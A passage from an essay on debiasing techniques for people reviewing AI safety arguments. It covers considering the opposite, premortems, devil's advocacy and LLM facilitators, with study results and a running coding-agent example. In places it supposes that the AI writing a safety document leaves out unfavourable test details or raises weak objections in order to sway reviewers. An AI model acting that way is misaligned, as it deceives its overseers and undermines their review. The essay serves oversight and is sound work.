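The opposite is clear when the question is whether a price is too high or too low, but a safety argument can fail in many ways, so a reviewer has to choose which ones to consider. Hirt and Markman tested whether this choice matters.

In their first study, 307 students read about a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter, then explained why taking risks might make someone better at the job, make them worse, or make no difference. Explaining one of these possibilities made it seem more likely. Explaining any second one returned ratings to the level of a control group that had explained nothing. The control group still estimated a correlation of 0.32 between risk-taking and success, even though the files had been balanced to show none. The second explanation removed the bias that the first had created, but apparently did not change what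 people already believed about firefighters.

The second study used 548 students and an invented football match. Explaining a narrow win and then a convincing win by the same team reduced bias about as much as explaining a win by each side. The facts people remembered still favoured the team they had written about, but their predictions didn't. This is hard to explain with selective accessibility, the theory that a judgment depends on the facts that come to mind. Hirt and Markman suggest that a second explanation makes the outcome seem less predictable, so people start imagining other possibilities for themselves.

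In the third study, 115 baseball followers read about all seven teams in a division and estimated the chance that one of them, the Montreal Expos, would finish first. The control group estimated 46%. People who first explained how the Expos might win estimated 69%. If they then explained how the Cardinals, the Cubs or a team of their own choice might win, the estimate fell to between 45% and 51%. If they instead explained how the Florida Marlins might win, a new team that nobody expected to do well, it fell only to 64%.

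People who explained how a plausible rival might win also ranked the Philadelphia Phillies higher in their predictions than people who explained only how the Expos might win. Few people in the first group had written about the Phillies, who were leading at the time and went on to win the division. Thinking about one realistic alternative seems to have made people notice another.

Reading a safety argument is a bit like the first explanation task, because the reader follows an account of why the system is safe. If the comparison holds, a reviewer can become less persuaded by the argument without finding its exact flaw, but the alternative they consider must be credible. A reviewer who considers only a far-fetched alternative, such as the coding agent secretly running a criminal scheme, may dismiss it and stay as confident as before. A model could exploit this by raising a few far-fetched objections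 in the document and answering them well, although these studies didn't test that.

### When reasons are hard to find

*When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) reported that listing fewer reasons worked better than listing more against hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how likely an outcome was once it is known. Students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Most learned who had won, and some of those then listed either two or ten ways the war could have gone differently.

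In the second of two experiments, 79 students estimated how likely the eventual winner of a war had been to win. Those who didn't know the outcome said 48%. Those who knew it said 58% if they listed nothing, 54% if they listed two other ways the war could have gone, and 68% if they were asked for ten. The 54% was not significantly lower than the 58%. The students found listing ten much harder than listing two, and those asked for ten came up with fewer than nine on average. Sanna and colleagues concluded that people take this difficulty as a sign that there weren't many other ways for the war to go. The first experiment, with 56 students, showed the same pattern.

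There are serious reasons to distrust these numbers. Lawrence Sanna resigned from the University of Michigan in 2012 after another psychologist reported odd statistical patterns in his work, according to Retraction Watch's *University of Michigan psychologist resigns following concerns by statistical sleuth Simonsohn* (2012). Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna* (2013) describes his eighth retraction, of a paper on feelings of ease whose data the retraction notice calls invalid. *When Debiasing Backfires* was not among the retracted papers. But in Replication Index's *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021), the psychologist Uli Schimmack looked at nine effects from Sanna's unretracted papers, including this one, and found that all nine were larger than one standard deviation, while other researchers' effects were typically much smaller. Norbert Schwarz,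 a co-author who was not present when Sanna ran the experiments, replied that the theory predicts the direction of the effect, not its size, and that he had no reason to think the pattern wouldn't replicate.

The backfire is therefore a plausible hypothesis rather than an established result. It also needn't be a mistake. If a mechanic who has sold hundreds of Opels struggles to say what is wrong with a price, the price is probably about right. Difficulty finding objections is informative to the extent that the person would have known of a problem if there were one. *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, a 2003 paper by Sanna and Schwarz, is consistent with this. People asked for twelve alternatives showed more hindsight bias, unless they attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge. The same doubts apply to that paper's data, but it still suggests a reasonable practice. A reviewer who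 runs out of objections should ask whether she knows enough to find more.

### A larger test on public servants

Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues (2020), in *Designing to Debias*, ran a much larger online experiment with 1,221 public managers and employees in the United Kingdom. In one task, participants set the maximum number of days for answering citizens' emails, after considering whether it should be more or less than a low anchor of 2 or a high anchor of 90. In the other, they rated a subordinate's performance out of 100, also after a low or high anchor. Half of the participants first wrote two reasons why the anchor was wrong, and the question specified the direction of the error ("too short", for example).

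| Task | Anchor | Average without reasons | Average with two reasons | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days to answer emails | 2 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 0.43 |
| Days to answer emails | 90 | 23.7 | 19.0 | 0.26 |
| Performance rating | Low | 69.7 | 71.7 | 0.23 |
| Performance rating | High | 88.2 | 81.6 | 0.76 |

Here *d* is the same measure as Hedges' *g*, without the correction for small samples. All four shifts were statistically significant. The gap between the anchors shrank by about 31% for the emails and 47% for the ratings, so more than half of the anchoring effect remained in both tasks. These estimates are more reliable than the car study's two thirds because each of the four groups had about 300 people.

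The team also compared managers with other employees, though it had not predicted a difference. Managers who saw the 90-day anchor did not significantly change their answer after giving reasons, while employees did. For the low performance rating, the pattern was reversed. Nagtegaal and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on context, but warn that the subgroups were too small to detect small effects. Only about 31% of the sample were managers, or roughly 90 per group. An effect that is significant in one subgroup but not in another can easily come from chance, so a company shouldn't use this result to decide which of its staff need the procedure.

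The experiment shows that people move away from an anchor when someone asks them why it is too low or too high, though the question itself may have encouraged them to move. Neither task had a correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether moving made their answers better. The evidence for choosing two reasons is also weak. The team relied partly on the 2002 backfire study and partly on six informal consultations, in which people slowed down at the third reason.

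A more recent experiment reduced anchoring much further by having people consult an AI model. In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team, a research consultancy, asked British and American adults how many babies are born in the United States each day. The true figure is about 9,900. Participants first compared it with a random anchor of 100 or 50,000. Without AI, the higher anchor raised the median answer by 24,000. Among people who had to message an AI model before answering, it raised the median by only 2,000. However, only 70% of that group finished the survey, against 94% of those without AI, so the two groups may not be fully comparable.

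The model probably helped simply because it had a roughly correct figure for the number of births. This was not a test of considering the opposite, and someone who has the right figure has little need for a debiasing procedure. In a safety review, the AI model is usually the source of the anchor, and reviewers have no comparable record to check it against.

### Two uses in the deployment example

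For example, a reviewer who has just read the coding agent's safety argument might follow the procedure by writing two reasons why its figure of 0.5% a year might be too low. One is that 3,000 clean sessions can't support such a low rate, and the other is that real sessions may be harder than the trial ones. Anyone who stops to think about the number could come up with these reasons, and the instruction prompts her to do that.

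It doesn't tell her what the number should be. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that the model has a sound basis for its 0.5%. In the remaining 20% of cases the figure means nothing, and she would guess 10%. Her overall estimate is then

0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.4%.

Of those 2.4 percentage points, 2.0 come from the possibility that the model's figure is worthless. If she had guessed 30% instead of 10% for that case, the total would be 6.4%. The exercise has moved her away from the anchor, but her new figure depends almost entirely on a guess she has very little basis for. It would be more useful to send the document back and ask where the 0.5% came from.

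The claim that the tests were hard enough contains no number to dispute, so the instruction becomes "Give two reasons why the agent might have failed these tests and still be able to do serious damage." A reviewer who has run such tests herself may well write that the agent had too little time or too few tools. Both are true in this example, and she could confirm them by checking the logs. A reviewer without that experience is more likely to write that no set of tests can cover everything. That is true of every safety argument, sound or unsound, so it can only make her stricter.

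Lord and colleagues' question may work better here because the reviewer answers it with a comparison rather than a list. She would ask what the developer would have said if the agent had passed the same tests, which would have counted as evidence that it was dangerous. The developer would probably have said that the conditions were artificial and that success there doesn't show what the agent would do in ordinary use. If that would be a fair objection to an alarming result, it also applies when the result is reassuring. The objection leads even a reviewer who has never run a capability test to ask what the conditions were. This use of the question is extrapolated from the death penalty experiment and would need its own trial.

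### Reasons the reviewer doesn't have

Reviewers of a safety argument may lack the information they need to argue the other way. Participants in these experiments had it, either in the materials or already in their heads. The mechanics had the Opel in front of them. The baseball followers thought of the Phillies after reading about all seven teams, and many would have known the current standings anyway. The firefighter files contained equal evidence for both sides.

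The deployment document is more like a baseball packet that covers only the Expos, because the model that wrote it left out the shorter time limit and the easy sessions. A reviewer can search her memory for reasons against the conclusion, but if she learned about the tests from this document, she won't find the decisive ones. She may also have trouble thinking of reasons and take that as reassurance, when the trouble comes from the model's omissions.

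A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can change a reviewer's score. The lenient reviewer from the first section accepts 90% of sound arguments and 60% of unsound ones, for a d′ of 1.03. Suppose that half of the unsound arguments have a flaw she can find by thinking about the text, as with the 0.5%, and the other half have one that appears only in the test logs. Suppose also that considering the opposite makes her more doubtful in general, so that she accepts only 80% of sound arguments. She can tell the arguments with hidden flaws from sound ones only by the faint signs she was already picking up, so the same doubts lower her acceptance of them to about 43%, and her d′ for them is still 1.03. If her acceptance of the arguments with visible flaws falls to 20%, her d′ for those rises to about 1.68.

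Across all the arguments, she accepts about 31% of the unsound ones and her d′ rises to roughly 1.3. A trial that mixed both kinds of flaw would therefore show a real improvement, but all of it would come from flaws visible in the text. To test whether the procedure helps against selective documents, a researcher would have to plant omissions as well as errors and score them separately.

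## Premortems

In a premortem, a reviewer assumes that a conclusion has already turned out wrong and works out what happened, whereas in considering the opposite she asks why it might be wrong. For the deployment example, she would imagine that a year has passed and the coding agent has caused a serious incident.

Reviewers of a safety case have some reason to start by assuming failure, because the writer does not try to map every way the system could fail. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) cites a 2011 warning by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson that a logically compelling case can hide plausible failures that nobody has examined. A reviewer who only follows the case from claim to evidence may miss those failures too.

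### How to run one

The psychologist Gary Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, described the method for teams that are about to start a project:

1. The team hears a briefing on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down every cause they can think of, including those they would normally keep quiet about for political reasons.
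4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one new cause, and they keep going round until the lists run out.
5. The project manager later goes through the full list for ways to strengthen the plan.

In one of Klein's examples, a team was developing software for planning military air campaigns. During the premortem, a team member who had said nothing in a long kickoff meeting pointed out that the software would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. The developers already had a powerful shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. People on the team already knew both the problem and the solution, and the premortem got them to speak up.

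Contractors at the Savannah River Site, an American nuclear facility, spend about half a day on a premortem. According to *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 position paper from EFCOG, a group of US Department of Energy contractors, the facilitator describes a failure so bad that colleagues avoid eye contact in the street. Participants then write silently for up to 20 minutes. The paper also suggests inviting a "wild card", someone who, much like an outside reviewer of a safety argument, has broad experience and no direct connection to the project.

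### Certainty and failure

The instruction has two ingredients: the outcome is certain, and it is a failure. Either could change how people think about a plan.

Psychologists use the term "prospective hindsight" for imagining that a future event has already happened. In a 1989 study of certainty by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, people who did this gave about 30% more reasons for the event than people who considered that it might happen. Klein's article presents the result as a 30% increase in "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes", but *The premortem*, an online chapter on the technique, points out that the researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons.

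The experiment doesn't support the word "correctly", but other writers have repeated the claim. *A Human-Centered Approach to Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), a design guide, repeats it almost unchanged, and EFCOG's paper for nuclear contractors claims an increase of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks. Suppose a reviewer lists thirteen reasons instead of ten. If the same share of them are real problems, she finds 30% more real problems but also has 30% more false leads to follow up. If none of the extra three is a real problem, she gets three more false leads and finds no more real problems.

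In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott compared imagining a plan's certain failure with imagining its certain success. They showed 53 students a notice from a university's IT department that gave everyone five days to change their passwords after a possible security breach. Some students imagined that this plan had failed completely, some that it had succeeded completely, and the rest did a filler task as a control. Confidence in the plan fell more among those who imagined failure (*d* = 0.81). Those who imagined success did not differ from the control group, so certainty alone doesn't seem to make people doubt a plan.

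In an earlier experiment by Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010), 178 students assessed a plan for dealing with an outbreak of H1N1 flu. Depending on their group, they did a premortem, listed pros and cons, listed only cons, wrote a critique, or did none of these. The premortem lowered confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or cons alone. The students who listed only cons also looked for problems, but without assuming that the plan had definitely failed, so that assumption probably contributed to the premortem's larger effect.

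### Why lower confidence is hard to interpret

*Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (Dickinson, 2018), which reviews this research, describes the flu result as a reduction in overconfidence. But students are overconfident only if their confidence exceeds the plan's real chance of success, which nobody knew. They may have become more realistic, or too pessimistic about a decent plan.

Confidence also recovered when the students went on to suggest solutions. It rose most in the premortem group, although nobody had tried the solutions. A safety reviewer's confidence could rise in the same way if the developer promises a fix for every item on the reviewer's list.

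A short calculation suggests why an imagined failure has such an effect. Take the reviewer from the previous section, who thought there was an 80% chance that the model had a sound basis for its figure of 0.5% a year, and would otherwise guess 10%. If a serious incident really happened within the year, the chance that the model's figure had been sound would fall to

(0.8 × 0.5%) / (0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 10%) = 0.4 / 2.4 ≈ 17%.

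So while the reviewer is imagining the incident, she is right to treat the document as probably wrong, which helps her find faults in it. Because the incident is imaginary, she should return to 80% when the exercise ends, adjusting only for what she found. Any pessimism beyond that only shifts her criterion.

### Whether the lists are any good

*The premortem* describes an experiment in which Gallop and colleagues (2016) compared premortems with brainstorming. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in one of the two methods. The teams then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse. Senior faculty members scored each risk for creativity and plausibility, and counted it as a "quality" risk if it scored above 70 on both. The premortem teams found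 significantly more quality risks.

The torpedo scenario came from a real project whose planners had missed some potentially catastrophic risks. The premortem teams were better at spotting those too. Of all the premortem experiments, this comes closest to checking teams' answers against known correct ones, and it is the most encouraging result for safety reviews. However, the sample was small. Each team had four to six people, so there were between 17 and 25 teams, or roughly ten per method. *How to Catch a Black Swan* (2018), Gallop's dissertation, reports that the premortem was superior in three of the hypothesis tests.

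Auditors looking for fraud resemble safety reviewers in that they examine accounts that other people wrote and may have distorted. *Impact of the Type of Audit Team Discussions* (Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa, 2009) reports an experiment with 111 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm. According to Dickinson, the auditors who did a premortem came up with more and better fraud risks than those who brainstormed.

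Imagining a failure may not account for all of a premortem's advantage over brainstorming. *Comparing the Outcomes of Nominal Group, Round Robin and Open Discussion* reports a field experiment with 2,614 auditors on 150 audits. Auditors who listed fraud risks alone before pooling them, or who took turns to speak, produced more unique risks than those who held an open discussion. A premortem includes both writing alone and taking turns, and a company could adopt those two steps without asking reviewers to imagine a failure.

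Psychologists at Michigan Technological University compared the premortem with a similar method, in which people imagine the worst case. In a 2017 experiment, 72 participants evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task. The two methods produced different kinds of reasons but did not differ significantly in the number of reasons or solutions. In a further experiment, 82 participants evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, and the premortem produced more reasons. This is mildly encouraging because reviewers also work on unfamiliar plans, but the experiments differed in other ways, and more reasons aren't necessarily better ones.

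The Savannah River records give a rough idea of how many risks premortems miss. Across 39 sessions, staff identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per session. On the projects that went on to compile a full risk register, premortems had identified 313 of the 425 risks, or 74%. Staff found the other 112 later, when they went through the project one element at a time. Serious risks made up 19% of those from the premortems, and EFCOG reports that the proportion was about the same in the later group, so the later reviews probably found about 20 serious risks that the premortems had missed. The true number of misses could be higher, since the register leaves out anything that neither method found. There was also no comparison group, and the premortem came first, when the obvious risks had not yet been identified.

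### What people do with the list

The clearest sign that a premortem can improve performance comes from studies of army cadets. In *Premortem light* (2016), 48 cadets worked in small teams on six field challenges, using a shortened premortem for half of the challenges and their usual planning for the rest. With the premortem, they made fewer errors, got stuck on one approach less often and took no longer overall. A fuller analysis in 2017, with 52 cadets, found much the same. The cadets carried out their own plans, so they could act immediately on whatever they had thought of.

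Teams do not always act on the problems they identify in a premortem. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams with 68 members in total through a year-long project. Each team named about 18 possible causes of failure, and one of the main themes was that the game was too complex. Most teams also proposed solutions, yet few scaled back their designs.

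*Problems with Premortems*, a conference paper by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2022), is more critical. Their poster of the same name covers three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total. Of these, 937 predicted basketball playoffs, 708 predicted their fantasy football results, 615 set themselves a health goal, and 85 solved anagrams. Some participants imagined doing badly and listed at least two reasons why. Others imagined doing well, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no such exercise.

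Imagining failure lowered people's confidence, especially compared with imagining success. It also made them more likely to blame things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, instead of their own skill or effort. People who imagined failure did no more than the other groups to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing a prediction.

These people were explaining their own failures, and a reviewer has less reason to protect someone else's plan. The risk of self-serving explanations is greater when the developer's staff run the premortem. They may write that an attacker got in or that a user was careless, which is more comfortable than writing that their tests were weak. An outside reviewer who had approved the agent might also have a self-serving explanation, that the developer left something out, though in the deployment example this would be true.

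### Reviewing someone else's plan

Klein recommends premortems partly for people who are "overinvested in a project". An outside reviewer is probably less attached to the project, so this benefit is smaller for her. She also knows less about the project, and the laptop problem came out only because someone on the team already knew about the laptops.

Outsiders can still learn from a premortem. An article for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes an external team that reviewed a couple of dozen US military concepts and strategies between 2002 and 2007. The team learned something new from a premortem every time. That is a good record for a search method, but if premortems turn up something in both sound and unsound plans, a reviewer can't reject a plan on that basis alone.

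The car experts in the previous section found fewer objections to a reasonable price than to an inflated one, so the number of objections was some evidence of whether the price was reasonable. A premortem may weaken that evidence, because the leader tells everyone that the plan has failed, and people will find causes of failure even for a good plan. The reviewer learns more by checking whether the causes apply than by counting them.

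Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lenient reviewer, who accepts 90% of sound arguments and 60% of unsound ones, turns each cause into a question and gets an answer. From the answers, she finds the flaw in half of the unsound arguments she would have accepted, but she also wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones she would have accepted. She now accepts 85.5% of sound arguments and 30% of unsound ones, so her d′ rises from 1.03 to about 1.58. The premortem caused this improvement only if it led her to ask questions she wouldn't have asked anyway, and no experiment has tested that with safety arguments.

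### A premortem on the coding agent

The reviewer imagines that the agent has caused a serious incident and writes down how. Her list might include these four causes:

| Cause | Question for the developer | What the answer would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty change went unnoticed for six months | Does "without harm" cover faults found later? | The document counts only harm within a session |
| The agent took on a harder job than any in the trial | What did the 3,000 sessions involve? | The sessions were easy |
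| An engineer approved a change without reading it | Who checks the agent's changes? | Neither of the omitted facts |
| With more time and tools, the agent did something it had failed to do in the tests | How long did the tests last, and which tools did the agent have? | The tests were too restricted |

She would probably think of the delayed fault, because she is looking back over a whole year instead of a single session. She also has a fair chance of finding out about the easy sessions. Serious incidents tend to happen on difficult or unusual jobs, so imagining one would naturally lead her to ask whether the trial included any such jobs.

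*Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System* (Bettin, Steelman and colleagues, 2022) describes a real premortem for a device that libraries would lend to people with little computer experience. One imagined failure was that a librarian made the device sound difficult to use. This made the design team realise that it had only worked with library staff who were keen on the programme. The team's experience was as unrepresentative as the agent's 3,000 sessions, but the designers could see this by thinking back over their own work, whereas the reviewer would have to ask the developer.

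She could easily miss the restricted tests because they took place before the deployment began, so she can describe the whole incident without mentioning them. One remedy, which nobody has tested, would be to have her imagine instead that an investigation has concluded that the tests never supported the developer's claim, and then explain why. That would direct her attention to the time limit and the missing tools even if no incident ever occurred.

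A premortem also does little to help her check the 0.5% figure. An incident in the first year is unlikely at that rate but possible, so imagining one gives her no reason to do the arithmetic on 3,000 clean sessions. Bettin and colleagues warn that a premortem can't guarantee completeness, and that in high-hazard fields it should complement more deliberate methods without replacing them.

A company might ask an AI model to write the list of causes. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, tested a related ability by asking models to predict which factual questions repeated forecasts of the same event would disagree on, in ways that could change the conclusion. For events from the forecasting site Metaculus, they used eleven prompts, one of them a premortem. The predicted questions matched the actual ones less often than a random shuffle would have. The models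 did badly even on basketball games, where they had read all the reports behind the forecasts. A disagreement between forecasts differs from a cause of failure, and the team did not score the premortem prompt separately. Still, a company that wants to rely on a model's list should first test the model on projects whose failures the company already understands.

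## Devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and real dissent

A reviewer who does a premortem or considers the opposite has to think of objections herself, but other people can also raise them. A devil's advocate is assigned to attack a proposal, whatever they privately think of it. In dialectical inquiry, someone uses the proposal's own data to build a rival proposal on opposite assumptions, and the decision makers compare the two. A real dissenter objects because she believes the proposal is wrong.

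In the deployment example, a devil's advocate might say that 3,000 sessions are too few and that the 0.5% figure has no source. In dialectical inquiry, someone would use the same tests to write a second document arguing that the company shouldn't deploy the agent yet. A real dissenter might be an engineer who ran the tests and thinks they were too short. All three could criticize the tests in the same words, but experiments suggest that listeners respond differently depending on whether the speaker believes the criticism.

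### Building a rival argument

Mason (1969) proposed dialectical inquiry for corporate planning in *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning*. He wanted a technique that would expose the assumptions under a plan, so that managers could reconsider them, and would also suggest better ones. He tried it on the strategic planning of a company called RMK Abrasives, and cited the results as support for the method and its ability to reveal assumptions. A later paper, *Assumptional Analysis*, set out a more systematic way of finding and challenging them. In outline, the procedure is:

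1. List the assumptions that the proposal needs in order to follow from its data.
2. Take the most important one and state a credible opposite.
3. Build the best proposal that follows from the same data and the opposite assumption.
4. Have someone argue for each proposal in front of the people who must decide.
5. Let those people settle which assumptions they accept, and decide on that basis.

The main assumption in the deployment example is that the tests represent real use. Suppose a reviewer thought, before seeing any results, that there was a 30% chance that the agent could do serious damage. If the tests represent real use, a dangerous agent might fail all of them only 10% of the time, while a harmless one always would. After the failures, the chance that the agent is dangerous drops to

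(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 4%.

Now take the opposite assumption, that the test conditions held the agent back so much that even a dangerous one would fail 95% of the time. The same results then give

(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 29%.

The failed tests are either strong evidence of safety or nearly worthless, depending on an assumption left out of the document. The rival proposal would be to repeat the tests under working conditions and meanwhile run a small number of sessions in which an engineer checks every change. Every figure is the same in both proposals, so it is fairly obvious that the reviewer should ask how the developer ran the tests. A devil's advocate could raise the same doubt in one sentence, but might not show how much depends on it.

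The method has some weaknesses. Since both sides use the same data, the rival argument can't contain the facts that the first document left out, and reviewers can only use it to decide where to look for them. The result also depends on which assumption people choose to reverse. If they reverse the assumption that the company's engineers are honest, they will write an argument about misuse without mentioning the tests. And the opposite of a wrong assumption isn't necessarily right. The tests might be a fair guide to some abilities and a poor guide to others. If so, a reviewer who picks a point midway between 4% and 29% has only added a second anchor. The counter-cases that some safety engineers write when they review a safety case can go wrong in the same way.

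### Ratings of the decisions

In a 1986 experiment, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared three ways for groups to work on a business strategy case. Some groups used dialectical inquiry, some used devil's advocacy, and the rest used consensus, talking until they reached a decision that everyone could accept. Judges rated the groups' recommendations and the assumptions behind them, and scored both higher in the dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy groups than in the consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry produced better-rated assumptions than devil's advocacy, but not better-rated recommendations. People in the consensus groups were happier with the process and more willing to accept the result.

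In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) used new data to compare groups with their own members. Groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry produced better-rated recommendations and assumptions than their average member did alone. Consensus groups did not, so it isn't clear what their discussions added.

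For a safety review, a more useful baseline than consensus is the "expert" approach, which researchers in this field also study. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* describes it as basing decisions on analyses and proposals by staff experts. This is close to what a reviewer does when she reads only the developer's document.

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than expert advice. Dialectical inquiry was not shown to do so on ill-structured tasks, which have no agreed method of solution, and neither method reliably beat the other. Safety review is an extreme example of such a task. In a later experiment, reported in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995), groups using devil's advocacy considered more alternatives and chose a higher-quality recommendation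 than groups using dialectical inquiry or expert advice. On this evidence, a company that could try only one of the two methods should probably start with a devil's advocate, which also takes less work than writing a second safety argument.

But quality ratings are weaker evidence than accuracy, because they measure how good a decision looks to the judges. A group that has argued for an hour will have more assumptions and objections to write down, and judges may reward these whether or not the group chose well. Judges who hadn't seen the test logs might well rate the deployment document highly.

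In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) similarly caution that although many studies find that disagreement makes groups share more information or think more creatively, more creative solutions aren't necessarily better. They also point out that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry impose a structure on the discussion, which could explain some of the benefit.

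### Objections that people mean

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has argued for decades that role-played dissent is a poor substitute for real dissent. One of her team's two 2001 studies compared a devil's advocate with an authentic dissenter. The advocate mostly prompted people to think of more support for the view they already held, a response psychologists call bolstering. If that happens in a safety review, the reviewers hear a routine objection, answer it and approve the agent with more confidence than before.

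In that study, people didn't know what the advocate really thought. The other study, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether this mattered. Some participants knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, some knew that the advocate disagreed with it, and some didn't know either way. The researchers measured the quantity and quality of participants' solutions, and the authentic dissenter did better than all three kinds of advocate.

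Most surprisingly, the advocate's sincere belief in the assigned position apparently wasn't enough once people knew the advocate had been given a role. Perhaps listeners treat an assigned objection as part of the procedure and feel they have dealt with it once they have heard it. Nemeth's own explanation, in *how to make the best decisions* (2018), an essay for the magazine Spirituality & Health, is that authentic dissent makes people search more widely and consider more alternatives, even when the dissenter is wrong.

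Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied this wider search directly in an experiment with 201 employees and managers. They formed three-person groups in which either everyone favoured the same option or one person disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. Real disagreement prevented confirmation bias in the groups' search for further information more effectively than devil's advocacy did, partly by affecting how confident people were. This result is useful for safety reviews because a reviewer who searches only for reassuring information may never open the test logs.

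Neither experiment shows that dissent leads to more correct decisions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested this in 2006 by giving 135 groups of three a hiring problem with four candidates, one of whom was the best. The problem was a hidden profile, meaning that each member got only some of the facts and the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling them. Groups are bad at such tasks. In the original 1985 experiment, 83% of groups chose correctly when every member had all the information, but only 18% did when it was divided among them.

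Groups whose members all began by favouring the same wrong candidate almost never found the right one. Groups whose members disagreed did significantly better, even if every member's first choice was wrong. They did better still if one member favoured the right candidate from the start. Disagreement helped mainly by making discussion more intense, and to some extent by making it less biased. General suspicion can't easily explain this result, since people can't identify the best of four candidates just by being stricter.

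A company that wants sincere disagreement, which it can't order, can ask each reviewer for a private verdict and then put reviewers with different verdicts on the same panel. It could also add a devil's advocate. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied groups that could keep putting money into a losing course of action. Groups did so less when their members had started with different preferences and one member also played devil's advocate.

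Disagreement still helps only if someone on the panel has relevant information to contribute. In a hidden-profile task, the group's members together have all the facts they need, but three reviewers who have read only the deployment document do not. An engineer who worked on the tests would help the panel more than another outsider who is inclined to disagree.

### Language models as devil's advocates

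People don't make ideal devil's advocates. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which they struggled to argue for points they didn't believe and became disliked or isolated when they constantly opposed others. A language model can keep raising objections without facing social or professional consequences.

The main early test was *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, by Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024). They had 350 people, in 120 groups of two or three, predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group saw a recommendation from a statistical model, RiskComp. In four of the five conditions, GPT-3.5 acted as devil's advocate. It argued against either RiskComp's recommendation or the group's majority view, and either posted three short criticisms at the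 start or took part in the discussion throughout.

Only the version of the advocate that argued against RiskComp throughout the discussion significantly improved accuracy compared with no advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations (*p* = 0.047). The standard deviation of a right-or-wrong answer is at most 0.5, so accuracy rose by no more than about 7 percentage points. With four versions, the chance that at least one would pass the 5% threshold by luck could be as high as 20%, so the result is suggestive at best.

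No version significantly reduced how often groups followed RiskComp when it was wrong, which is the error that matters most in a safety review. This may be because the advocate, GPT-3.5, had no information about a gap in RiskComp's training data. Chiang and colleagues had deliberately trained RiskComp without any data on Black defendants with relatively few prior offences, and in the experiment it was right about only 37.5% of them. The improvement in accuracy came mainly from the other defendants. GPT-3.5 was given the defendant's profile and RiskComp's recommendation, and in one group its output raised the relevant question of whether RiskComp was biased against Black defendants, but it had no facts to support the challenge. An advocate given only the deployment document would be similarly limited in challenging the tests.

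The groups with the most successful advocate rated their own performance lowest of all the groups, and they thought their teammates' information was less useful than people without an advocate did. A company that relies on surveys of its reviewers to judge whether a devil's advocate helps could drop one that works.

GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, and it sometimes annoyed people by repeating itself. Newer experiments mostly use the model more broadly, as a facilitator. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay and colleagues (2025) assigned 1,475 people to 281 groups that worked on a hidden profile task. A GPT-4o facilitator got people to share more information but did not significantly improve their decisions, and neither did a human one. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), from Google DeepMind, also reports no significant improvement from facilitation on its group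 measure, in two studies where 879 people divided money between charities.

The best result so far comes from *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), which gave 138 groups of three a hidden profile about hiring a faculty member. After each message, GPT-5 judged whether it would help to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or play devil's advocate. It argued for an alternative when people seemed to be agreeing too quickly, although it had not been told which candidate was best. The share of groups that agreed on the right candidate rose from 32.6% to 56.5%. It made no difference whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

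That is a large improvement, but the experiment can't show how much of it came from devil's advocacy, because the same groups usually got summaries too. The measure also counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and the odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high in groups with a facilitator as in the others. So part of the rise may come from groups that would otherwise have split two to one in favour of the right candidate. A devil's advocate is supposed to slow agreement down, so it would be interesting to know whether the summaries caused most of the improvement.

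Researchers have given less attention to AI systems that do dialectical inquiry, as Liu, Manson and colleagues (2026) note about strategic decisions in *Shaping The Tool Or Shaping The Mind*. This gap is unfortunate, because the method's main drawback is the time it takes to write a rival safety argument, and a model could draft one in minutes.

### When the objection comes from an AI

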